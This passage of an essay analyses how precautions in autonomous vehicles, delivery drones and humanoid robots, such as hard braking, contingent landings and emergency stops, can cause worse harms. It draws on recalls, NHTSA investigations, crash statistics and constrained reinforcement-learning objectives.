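In the braking rule, the score would replace *C*, the severity of hitting the thing ahead. Braking is justified when *p*, the probability that the object is there, exceeds *qR*/*C*. With the earlier figures of *q* = 0.05 and *R* = 10, *qR* is 0.5, so the threshold is above 1 whenever *C* is below 0.5. Braking is then not justified even if the object is certain to be there. A car can therefore detect a pole correctly and still drive into it, and better detection would not help.

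But a low score alone should not have kept the car from stopping. In an alley with nobody behind, *q* is close to zero, so almost any value of *C* is a good reason to stop. Waymo has not explained this, but the software may have discarded low-scoring objects before weighing anything, or counted the nuisance of stopping for every weed in the road as a reason to keep going.

The recall covers software going back to March 2022, and the other three conditions help explain how a wrong score could go unnoticed for so long. For most of that time, a hard edge on the map or some other nearby object would have kept the cars away from poles, whatever score the poles had. Someone who tested only the whole system would have seen it avoid poles and had no reason to suspect the score.

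Waymo updated the software in all 672 affected cars to improve their response to poles and similar permanent objects. It also added hard road edges to the map near those objects, and every car had both changes by June 6. The company did not say whether the new software gives poles a higher score or avoids them regardless of their score. If it avoids poles regardless of their score, a low wall with a wrong score could cause the same kind of crash.

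### Hard braking in front of motorcycles

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, recalled its software because its cars braked hard unnecessarily. Zoox described two crashes in its filing, both involving converted test cars driving themselves with a safety driver on board. In Las Vegas on April 24, 2024, a car braked "unnecessarily hard" for a cyclist next to it while a motorcyclist behind was speeding up, apparently to overtake. The motorcycle hit the back of the car. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox car and crossed the car's lane from left to right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the car.

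Zoox did not say what its software expected the car to collide with in San Francisco, but NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025) describes the fault as hard braking when a motorcyclist rapidly approaches from behind or a cyclist enters a nearby crosswalk. The car therefore seems to have braked because of the motorcycle behind it. Braking makes a rear-end collision more likely because the motorcycle then closes in faster. Under the braking rule, the motorcycle should have raised *q* and counted as a reason not to brake.

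*R*, the severity of being hit from behind, also rises when the vehicle behind is a motorcycle. In the earlier example, hitting the obstacle ahead was ten times as bad as being hit from behind. That may be reasonable when the vehicle behind is a car, but motorcyclists don't have a car's body to protect them. If the two collisions are equally bad, with *C* and *R* both at 100, the threshold for braking rises from a one-in-200 chance that the obstacle is real to one in 20.

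Zoox took temporary measures the day after each crash and reported both crashes to NHTSA, which opened an investigation on May 10, 2024. The company updated its converted test cars on July 30 and its driverless cars on November 7. In meetings with the agency, it argued that neither problem was a safety defect, because the situations were rare and the severity was low. It filed the recall of 258 vehicles on March 13, 2025, after a committee decision that it attributed partly to "NHTSA's position".

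Zoox was right to argue about expected harm, but NHTSA's findings make the company's claim of low severity look doubtful. The agency asked Zoox for data on hard braking and found that Zoox's cars had contributed to four collisions, according to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025). All four involved vulnerable road users (pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists), and three caused injuries. NHTSA did not publish how serious the injuries were or how far the cars had driven, so outsiders cannot calculate the expected harm per mile. One of the four collisions was not reportable under the Standing General Order, so a count based only on reports filed under that order would have missed it.

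The evidence that the fix worked is also incomplete. Zoox told NHTSA that neither problem had recurred after April 28, 2024, but the temporary measures were in force for the first few months of that period, so the update explains only part of that result. NHTSA closed its investigation on March 31, 2025, citing the recall and Zoox data that showed the hard braking had been resolved. Neither Zoox nor NHTSA published how the updated cars respond when a cyclist does cut in front, so the public evidence doesn't show whether the cars still brake when they need to.

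### Getting out of the way of cross traffic

Zoox issued another recall in December 2025, for 332 vehicles whose software could make them cross lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists three causes: errors in labeling double-parked vehicles, sudden changes of route, and "poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic". After some of these crossings, the vehicle stopped in front of the oncoming lane.

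The attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic, like Cruise's pull-over, were meant to keep the road clear but could put the car in a more dangerous place. A car stuck in an intersection holds people up and risks a side impact, while one in front of an oncoming lane risks a head-on collision.

Zoox found 62 unnecessary crossings between August 26 and December 5, 2025. It did not break them down by cause, so only a few may have come from attempts to keep an intersection clear. None led to a collision, but 62 crossings are too few to show that the risk is low. When something has not happened in *n* independent trials, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its probability at about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence, so the chance of a collision per crossing could be as high as about 5 percent. A software update on November 7 addressed some of the causes, and another on December 19 addressed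 more.

### Two Teslas stopped on freeways

At about 9:25 p.m. on October 6, 2025, a Tesla Model 3 was stopped in the center eastbound lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. A semi-trailer truck tried to avoid it but clipped its rear, then hit a guardrail and overturned. The collision pushed the Tesla into the side of a second truck, and the Tesla's driver died. The Florida Highway Patrol said it did not know why the car had stopped. Just after 3 a.m. on October 31, a Ford pickup hit another stationary Model 3 from behind on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and that driver died too.

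Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, connected both crashes to Tesla's driver assistance. Under the Standing General Order, Tesla must report a crash if the system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact, and heavily redacted versions of these reports are public. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* matched the Florida crash to one of them by city, car model, month and time of day. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, matched the Arizona crash to another. In both reports, Tesla marked the system as "Verified Engaged" and gave the car's speed as 0 mph.

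The Next Web's *Tesla’s driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* presents the two cases together, but it relies on Electrek's work, so it isn't independent confirmation. The matching still looks sound, at least for the Florida case, where Tesla's timestamp is within minutes of the time the police gave.

Both cars were stationary in live freeway lanes, and driver assistance was probably on at or shortly before the impact. Nobody has established that driver assistance caused the cars to stop. Tesla redacted its narrative of the Florida crash and the software version, so the public cannot tell whether that car was using Autopilot or the more advanced Full Self-Driving.

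Electrek calls unneeded braking the obvious candidate for the cause of the Florida crash, since Tesla has a long record of complaints about it. But a car that brakes for something harmless would not necessarily stop completely or stay stopped. Electrek also suggests that the driver had a medical emergency and the system held the car in place. Many driver-assistance systems stop the car when the driver stops responding, a hand-set precaution against a moving car with nobody in control. If that happened here, the stop would meet the purpose test, and the question would be whether the car could have reached the shoulder. The driver may also have stopped the car, since the reporting rule covers systems engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before a crash. In that case, the crash would not fit the pattern.

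The similarity of the two crashes is weaker evidence of a shared cause than it seems. Electrek was searching Tesla's reports for matches to unexplained crashes, and such a search can turn up similar cases with different causes. Tesla's reports indicate that it holds data from both cars' event recorders, which could probably show whether the cause was the same.

### A drone that descended onto a cart

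The clearest example of the pattern in these records comes from a test that Amazon designed to be difficult. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone has six propellers, weighs up to 82 pounds and drops packages from about 13 feet. If it meets unexpected weather, obstacles or air traffic, it can make what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing". FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* explains that to do this, the drone switches to vertical flight and scans its surroundings for a clear place to land.

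On February 21, 2025, Amazon tested this procedure at its range in Pendleton, Oregon. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the testers put a cart in the delivery area, and while the MK30 hovered above it, an employee flew another drone overhead. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended and hit the cart. The MK30 came to rest on the ground nearby, then made an unplanned takeoff, started to oscillate and crashed. The crash badly damaged the MK30 but injured nobody.

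This incident clearly meets the purpose and cause tests. The drone descended to avoid the other aircraft, and without the descent it would not have hit the cart. The expectation test is harder to apply because a collision in the air could drop two aircraft into a customer's yard, so descending might be right even if it meant hitting a cart. Landing a few feet to one side would have been better, but the drone would have needed to detect the cart, and the NTSB does not say whether it did. The agency did not visit the site and relied on Amazon's account, which reported no mechanical failure. The NTSB gave the probable cause as a failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control.

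The test served its purpose by exposing the problem on a closed range, with a cart as the obstacle. In November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a delivery in Waco, Texas, then made a contingent landing that hurt nobody, FLYING reported. One success and one failure in a deliberately hard test are too few to estimate how often contingent landings succeed.

### Motors that stopped in the air

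Two other MK30s crashed at Pendleton within minutes of each other on December 16, 2024. One cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet and the other at 183 feet, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report based on NTSB documents. DroneDJ (2025) likewise reported that false altitude readings had led the software to register a landing. Without air resistance, a drone falling from 217 feet would hit the ground at about 80 mph.

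The NTSB attributed one of the crashes to "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to the finding reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Bloomberg also pointed to the update, reporting that it had made the drones' lidar, a laser sensor that measures the distance to the ground, more prone to errors in rain. But the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING.

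Stopping the propellers after landing protects anyone who walks up to the drone, but it is also how a flight normally ends, so these crashes fit the purpose test only loosely. They are more useful as an example of two errors that cause very different amounts of harm. Let *p* be the chance that the drone is on the ground, *S* the expected harm of leaving the propellers running for a moment if it is, and *F* the expected harm of a fall if it is not. Cutting the power is better only when *p* × *S* > (1 − *p*) × *F*. If *F* is a thousand times *S*, the software should cut the power only when *p* is above 99.9 percent. It can also wait a second and check again, which does almost no harm.

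A drone can be surer that it has landed if it requires more than one sensor to agree. Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had a lidar and two metal prongs that pushed in when the drone touched down. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that two of these three sensors had to agree before the drone registered a landing. If each sensor gives a false landing signal once in a thousand checks, and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong together about three times in a million checks. Even if a bad update made the lidar signal a landing all the time, the drone would stay in the air unless one of the prongs was also wrong, which would happen in about two checks in a thousand.

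Amazon removed the prongs from the MK30. Its spokesperson called Bloomberg's account misleading, said Amazon had found other ways to do the prongs' job, and said it was irresponsible to assume the old design would have prevented the crashes. A working substitute could be just as good as the prongs, but whatever backup the MK30 had in December did not prevent a false landing signal from stopping the motors, and the drones fell. In March 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration approved changes to the altitude-sensing system. Amazon says it now uses several sensor inputs, so one bad lidar reading cannot cause an accident.

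### When cutting the power is the hazard

A walking robot, like a drone in the air, falls if it loses power. Most factory machines, by contrast, are safest switched off in an emergency. A robot arm on a fixed base brakes or coasts to a standstill and stays there. Emergency stop buttons on factory machines often cut power immediately, which safety engineers call a Category 0 stop.

The established standards assume that a machine is safe once it has no power, but a two-legged robot needs power and working software to stay upright. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. Prather and Keller (2025) write in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* that the average humanoid robot weighs 66 kilograms (145 pounds) and that, in a catastrophic failure, it could fall and trap whatever is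 underneath it, including pets, toddlers and elderly people.

Cutting a moving robot's power is meant to stop it from hitting someone (the target risk), but can make it fall on them (the countervailing risk). The countervailing risk depends heavily on where people are standing. The person most likely to need the emergency stop is already close to the robot, and is therefore also the person it is most likely to fall on.

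Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a work cell to see how much of the problem existing equipment could solve. A Unitree G1 humanoid robot moved one-inch cubes between two workstations in a space of about 3 by 1.5 meters. A light curtain, which detects anything that breaks its beams, guarded the open side. When someone crossed it or pressed the emergency button, a safety-rated controller sent the robot a wireless command to stop. The robot then stood still and kept its balance until a person reset the system. It also stopped and stood if the wireless connection failed.

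Engineers can use standard methods to calculate the reliability of the equipment outside the robot. In a Siemens reference design, the parts that detect the emergency and decide to stop have a combined rate of about 5.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, or roughly one in 19,000 years of continuous operation. Engineers can also calculate a failure rate for the last step in that design, a pair of switches that cut the power. In the humanoid, the last step is balancing software on a computer with no safety rating, and nobody has a failure rate for it. The overall reliability of the stop is therefore unknown, even if the light curtain is very reliable.

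A walking robot may also be unable to stop in the middle of a stride or a fast turn without falling. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes training a neural network to judge whether the robot could still stop safely from its present state. A safe stop ends in a stable posture that the paper calls a "minimum risk condition", close to the term used for driverless cars. Ding and colleagues explain that the monitor is meant to intervene before a safe stop becomes impossible, but they object that it gives a level of confidence rather than a guarantee that a regulator could certify.

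Forcing a running robot to stop upright can be worse than letting it fall in a controlled way. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a system that learns to estimate whether a stop is still possible and switches to a falling policy if it is not. In simulation, a G1 humanoid came to a stable stop in 96.4 percent of 179,650 trials that began from movements unlike those in its training. When the system predicted that a stop was possible, it was right 99.78 percent of the time.

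These are good results, but the choice between stopping and falling also depends on severity. Let *f* be the chance that an attempt to stop upright fails, *U* the severity of the resulting uncontrolled fall, and *K* the severity of a controlled fall. Trying to stop is better when *f* × *U* < *K*. If an uncontrolled fall is three times as bad as a controlled one, the robot should try to stop whenever the chance of failure is below one in three. If a child were standing on the side where the robot plans to fall, *K* would be much higher, and even a doubtful attempt to stay upright might be better. The learned estimates predict whether the robot can stop, so they provide *f* but not *U* or *K*.

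ISO, the international standards body, is drafting a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". That definition implies that removing power can be dangerous. In June 2026 the text was still a committee draft. A planned second part will cover how companies fit the robots into particular workplaces. The standard will apply only where the public has no access or restricted access. It will not cover household robots, so it will not address the risks to toddlers and pets that worry Prather and Keller.

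## Statistics on unneeded braking and its cost

Recall filings like Zoox's show that a precaution can hurt people, but they rarely show how often. The rate is the number of harms divided by the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven or uses of the brake, and outsiders usually lack data on those opportunities.

### Phantom braking in 695,000 Teslas

NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected slowdowns in Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y in February 2022 and closed it on June 29, 2026. The slowdowns happened while drivers were using Tesla's adaptive cruise control, including as part of Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported the closure on July 2.

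NHTSA's closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), describes a typical car at highway speed losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, with nothing ahead in its lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes. NHTSA received 1,182 complaints from drivers and Tesla had 25,731 reports, for a total of 25,900 without duplicates. NHTSA found no crashes, injuries or deaths among them.

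That is about one report for every 27 cars, but the share of cars affected may be much smaller. NHTSA also lists 3,547 vehicle identification numbers, without explaining which reports they cover. If they cover all of them, each affected car averaged about seven reports, and the problem affected only one car in 200. Neither figure is a rate per mile, because NHTSA did not publish how far the cars had driven with cruise control on.

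Following distance helps explain the lack of crashes. At 70 mph, a driver two seconds behind has a gap of about 205 feet. If the car in front loses 20 mph over two seconds and the driver behind does nothing, the gap shrinks by only 29 feet, and the driver has another six seconds to react. Someone following half a second behind would have less than one second.

With zero crashes in 25,900 reports, the rule of three gives a chance of a crash below about one in 8,600 per reported slowdown. Under the braking rule, very little evidence of an obstacle is enough to justify a slowdown with so little risk. But the risk is low partly because drivers cut the slowdowns short by pressing the accelerator, and a driverless car has nobody to do that.

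The count of zero may also be too low. After a rear-end crash, police and insurers usually blame the driver behind, and the driver in front may never think of reporting a software fault. But a driver whose car braked for nothing and was hit would have more reason to complain than one who was only frightened, so a few unreported crashes are plausible but a large number seems unlikely. The two Tesla drivers who died on freeways in October 2025 were in cars that had stopped completely, so the investigation is of little use for understanding those crashes.

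### What the complaint counts measure

Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the slowdowns. Complaints then rose:

| Date | Total complaints to NHTSA |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 99 |
| February 16, 2022 (investigation opened) | 314 |
| May 4, 2022 | 758 |
| June 29, 2026 (investigation closed) | 1,182 |

The February figure comes from the closing summary. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), written when the case opened, gives 354. The May figure comes from a letter NHTSA (2022) sent to Tesla.

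NHTSA observed that complaints tended to arrive around public events, including an earlier recall and the opening of the investigation, which was in the news, so the complaint counts don't show that the updates made the cars worse. The later decline is hard to interpret for the same reason. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Better software probably explains some of the decline, but owners may also have grown used to the problem or stopped using cruise control.

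The agency closed the case because reports had dwindled, the cars had stayed in their lanes, and the slowdowns had not brought following vehicles close enough to cause a collision. It called this "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers" and added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

Some of the data was consistent with a link to Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla's cars use machine-learning software to interpret camera images, but NHTSA did not say whether the fault was in that software or in a rule that engineers had written for responding to the images.

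Drivers in France have made more alarming complaints about a different system, automatic emergency braking. *Drivers in France take legal action over 'phantom braking'* (Topalidou, 2026) reported that eleven drivers had filed a legal complaint about cars that stopped suddenly, and that the Transport Ministry was investigating possible software or sensor faults. Caradisiac's *Freinage fantôme* (2026) describes the case as a group action before the court in Aix-en-Provence. Eleven complaints are enough to justify an investigation, but they don't show how often such stops happen. Caradisiac's *Les freinages fantômes* (2026) warns that the stops are especially dangerous for motorcyclists, as Zoox's collisions also suggest.

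### What emergency braking prevents

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not braked hard enough. It is separate from the cruise control that slowed the Teslas, so the Tesla figures don't measure AEB's false alarms. Engineers usually set AEB's braking thresholds by hand, even where a machine-learning model recognizes the obstacle.

The benefits of AEB are large. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the rule that made AEB compulsory, cites estimates by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that AEB cuts front-to-rear crashes by 50 percent and pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 percent. In 2025, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, a data-sharing project between NHTSA and carmakers, estimated that AEB cut front-to-rear crashes by 46 percent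 in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 percent in those from 2021 to 2023. It estimated a reduction of only 9 percent in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles.

The front-to-rear figures count crashes in which the equipped car hits the one ahead. Harm caused by braking would show up in crashes in which another vehicle hits the equipped car from behind. IIHS researcher Cicchino (2017) measured both in *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Reducing Front-to-Rear Crash Rates*. Cars with a warning system and AEB hit the vehicle ahead 50 percent less often but were hit from behind 20 percent more often.

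That increase may not come from unneeded braking. A car that stops just short of a real obstacle also gives the driver behind less time to react, so a rear-end collision may replace a worse frontal one. The systems in the study are also old now. Still, the result shows that the countervailing risk can be large enough to measure.

If every car had AEB, the rear car's system would halve the risk of a rear-end crash, while the front car's would raise it by 20 percent. If these effects multiply, rear-end crashes would fall to 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 of their former number, a reduction of 40 percent instead of 50. AEB would still be well worth having, but counting only the crashes in which the equipped car hits another would overstate its benefit.

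### Testing for braking that nobody needs

The rule created Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which tests for both missed obstacles and unneeded braking. In the tests for missed obstacles, a car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, or 50 mph if the driver does not brake. It must also avoid pedestrian dummies in daylight and in darkness. Beyond the test speeds, the brakes must act at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians, as Perez (2026) notes in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*.

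Two tests, both at 50 mph, check for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel trench plate, which road crews use to cover holes and which can register on radar as an obstacle. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. AEB fails if it adds 0.25 g or more of deceleration (about 5.5 mph per second) beyond any braking by the driver.

Typical Tesla slowdowns work out to an average deceleration of 0.15 to 0.9 g, so many would have exceeded this limit. But the standard would not have detected them, because they came from cruise control and many happened near shadows, which neither test includes.

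A track test also can't measure how often a car brakes for nothing. A car that did so once every 10,000 miles would almost certainly pass both tests. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a car does so less than once in 100,000 miles would take about 300,000 miles of driving without a case, by the same rule of thumb as before. While preparing the rule, NHTSA considered requiring cars to store data instead of passing the false-activation tests, but it kept the tests. Stored data from ordinary driving could have supplied the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

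NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. In 2019, nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles led to 1,798 deaths and 574,000 injuries. At those rates, unneeded braking would have to cause about 93,000 extra rear-end crashes a year (about 4 percent of the 2019 total) to cancel the rule's benefit in injuries, and about 443,000 (about 20 percent) to cancel its benefit in lives. If the number fell between the two, the rule would save lives but increase injuries, and judging it would require deciding how many injuries are as bad as a death. Nothing published suggests that unneeded braking causes crashes on that scale, but nobody has published a good count of such crashes.

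### Two more years for carmakers

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for meeting the standard from September 1, 2029, to September 1, 2031. Small manufacturers would have until 2032. NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison said in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected." Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that current systems have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

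In 2024, the agency argued that the technology was ready because many 2019 and 2020 models had repeatedly avoided the obstacles in its tests, even at speeds above those in its procedures at the time. The two statements are compatible because the standard allows no contact, and many cars can do well in some tests while few pass all of them every time.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical and insurance groups, called the delay unnecessary. Its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) points out that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of AEB and that carmakers had more than five years to prepare. The group also finds it odd that the government is speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking too. The National Consumers League (2026) also objected.

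The 90 percent figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of those systems only have to work at low speeds. The objection that delay would lead to more deaths is stronger. If the cars from one model year save about 362 lives over their lifetime, a two-year delay would lead to roughly 700 more deaths. The number would be lower if many cars meet the standard early or already provide much of the benefit.

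The opposing risk is that carmakers rush to pass the missed-obstacle tests by making their systems brake on weaker evidence. NHTSA has asked the public for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking, which suggests that it does not yet have enough data to estimate this risk.

According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins, the 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts the proposed delay, and a court challenge to the standard is on hold.

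### Waymo's injury rate and who gets the blame

A fleet can have few injury crashes and still be rear-ended often. According to Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

Lee (2024), in *Human drivers keep rear-ending Waymos*, looked at the 23 most serious crashes in about the first 22 million driverless miles. In 16 of them, a human driver had hit the Waymo from behind. This high share doesn't by itself show that Waymos brake too much, because it also depends on how many other crashes they have. A car that almost never causes a crash will mostly have crashes that other people cause, and rear-end crashes are a common kind. If Waymo eliminated every other crash, the share would rise to 100 percent with no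 change in braking.

A better test compares rates for each type of crash. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them at Waymo, did this for 56.7 million miles of Waymo driving in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96 percent lower for Waymo's cars than for human drivers, and Waymo's cars were not significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types. This is good evidence against a large problem with unneeded braking, but it can't exclude a small one, particularly if a category combines crashes in which a Waymo car hits someone with those in which someone hits it.

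Results also depend on which crashes are counted. Waymo's injury figures include any injury crash its cars are in, whoever was at fault. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), working with the insurer Swiss Re, used liability claims instead. They found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Liability claims are useful because insurers have checked them, but the driver behind usually pays for a rear-end crash, so a car that braked for nothing and got hit would often be missing from these figures. The driving competition that Hiratsuka and colleagues entered has the same limitation.

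Some harm to third parties is even harder to count. When a robotaxi brakes, the driver behind may swerve and hit a cyclist without the robotaxi touching anyone. NHTSA's reporting order covers crashes that a car's braking contributed to, but a company can only report the crashes it knows about.

Human crash data is also incomplete. NHTSA estimates that police never receive reports of about 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises its human baseline to account for them. Without that adjustment, the 82 percent reduction would still be about 74 percent. The small number of expected deaths is a more serious limitation. At the national average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about three over the distance Waymo has covered. With so few deaths, a policy could double one rare kind of fatal crash without a detectable change in the total.

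### Driving instead of flying

People also avoid one hazard by taking on a worse one. In the year after the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans avoided flying and some drove instead, although driving is much more dangerous per mile. Gigerenzer (2006) estimated in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* that about 1,500 people died on the road as a result.

He compared the number of fatal crashes in each month with the average for that month in the preceding years. Until the attacks, 2001 had been close to average. The number was above average in each of the next twelve months, and traffic on interstate highways also rose. His estimate is the sum of the monthly excesses, so it includes the effect of anything else that made the roads deadlier in those months.

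Su and colleagues (2009) suggested in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* that stress had made people drive worse after the September 11 attacks. They found that traffic deaths in the last months of 2001 rose most clearly in the Northeast, close to the attacks, without a matching rise in driving there. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) replied in *9/11, Act II* that deaths had risen more in states where driving had risen more.

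A rough check suggests that extra driving explains only part of the 1,500 deaths. The US had about 1.5 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2001, so 1,500 deaths would correspond to 100 billion extra miles. Airlines flew roughly 500 billion domestic passenger miles a year. A fifth of that travel would have had to move to the roads, with one person in each car, but the drop in flying over the year was smaller. A third of Gigerenzer's figure would still be about 500 deaths, more than the number of people aboard the four hijacked planes.

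Only the monthly totals suggested that something had changed. Investigating crashes one at a time could not have identified these deaths, because each was an ordinary road accident.

### Trades that a total can hide

Totals that add together harms of different severity hide those differences. In the 2019 figures, about one in 320 people hurt or killed in rear-end crashes died, compared with about one in 13 pedestrians hurt or killed.

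Suppose a software update makes a fleet's cars slower to brake, which prevents 20 rear-end casualties a year but adds one pedestrian casualty. The total falls by 19, and the company can truthfully report far fewer casualties. But at the 2019 rates, the 20 rear-end casualties would have included 0.06 deaths on average, and the one pedestrian casualty adds 0.08, so the update increases the expected number of deaths.

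With differences this small, the fleet could run for a decade without an extra death that would reveal the problem. Uber's one-second delay before hard braking similarly reduced unneeded braking but increased the risk of braking too late. As long as no pedestrian was in the way, Uber's test statistics could only have shown the benefit.

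## Ways to write relative severity into an objective

Like a fleet's casualty total, an objective that treats all collisions alike can hide cases where a machine avoids one hazard by causing a worse one. A machine that follows such an objective can make that trade every time it picks an action. Designers can specify that some collisions are worse than others in several ways, and these can lead to opposite actions in the same situation.

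Suppose that a car is about to reach an object in its lane and can either brake or swerve. The numbers are invented, and each action leads to at most one of the outcomes:

| Outcome | Severity | Chance if the car brakes | Chance if it swerves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the object | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| Is struck from behind | 5 | 5% | 0 |
| Hits a cyclist | 100 | 0 | 2% |
| Any collision | | 15% | 3% |
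| **Expected harm** | | **1.25** | **2.1** |

Swerving makes a collision five times less likely, but its expected harm is higher, and nearly all of that comes from the cyclist.

### Weighted sums

The simplest objective multiplies the probability of each harm by a weight and adds up the results: objective = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … If each weight equals the severity of its harm, the objective is the expected harm, and a car that minimizes it will brake.

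The sum includes only the harms the designer put in. If the designer leaves out the cyclist, the total for swerving drops from 2.1 to 0.1, and the car swerves. Leaving out the rear-end collision instead would lower the total for braking only from 1.25 to 1, and the car would still brake. An omission matters when the missing harm is big enough to change the ranking, but a designer who has forgotten a harm can't check that.

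An objective that lists every harm can still lead to the wrong choice if it also rewards other things, such as progress. If braking loses the car more than 0.85 points of progress, the car swerves even with the right weight on the cyclist. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar warning about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn reward. An agent that loses 100 points for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects to gain more than that elsewhere. The textbook presents constraints as a way to separate "what we want" from "what must not happen."

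### Limits on harm

A constraint puts a cap on a harm instead of a price. The usual model in safe reinforcement learning, according to *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It keeps reward and harm apart:

- maximize the expected reward,
- subject to: the expected cost *C*ᵢ is at most the limit *d*ᵢ, for every kind of cost *i*.

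Suppose the objective only limits the overall collision rate, counting all collisions equally, and the limit is 5 percent. Swerving causes a collision 3 percent of the time and braking 15 percent, so the car swerves. With a limit of 20 percent, both actions are allowed and the car chooses the one with the higher reward. With a limit of 1 percent, neither is allowed. Any limit that allows braking also allows swerving, so tuning the limit can't correct the mistake.

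Costs of this kind are easy to find in current research. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a collision cost of 1 when two agents come closer than a set distance and 0 otherwise. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) includes yes-or-no costs for hitting solid obstacles, though some of its other costs grow with the size of the violation. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a single cost between 0 and 1, with a single threshold.

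A single cost can still reflect severity. If the cost is 1 for hitting the cyclist, 0.1 for hitting the object and 0.05 for being struck from behind, the expected cost is 0.0125 for braking and 0.021 for swerving. A limit of 0.015 then allows only braking. The designer has to supply the severities, as with a weighted sum.

The other remedy is to set a separate limit for each harm. If the limits are 1 percent for cyclists and 12 percent for objects, the car must brake. If they are 3 percent for cyclists and 5 percent for objects, it must swerve, even though the cyclist limit is still stricter. Separate limits therefore work only if the designer sets them in sensible proportion.

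Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, tested separate limits on Safety Gymnasium, a popular set of simulated tasks. In one task, a car drives to a goal, and the benchmark adds entering hazard areas, touching vases and pushing vases into a single cost. An agent trained with one limit on the total earned a reward of 12.5 at a cost of 17.2. At one of several settings, an agent trained with a limit for each harm earned 14.15 at a cost of 12.45. The separate limits also showed that avoiding pushing vases reduced the reward most, because relaxing that limit raised the reward far more than relaxing either of the others.

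Training usually enforces a limit with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty weight that rises while the harm exceeds its limit and falls while it is below. At any moment the agent is therefore maximizing a weighted sum again, but training sets the weights. They reflect how hard each limit is to meet, which may have little to do with how bad the harm is. Once cyclist collisions are safely below their limit, their weight falls to zero, and the agent gains nothing by preventing more of them.

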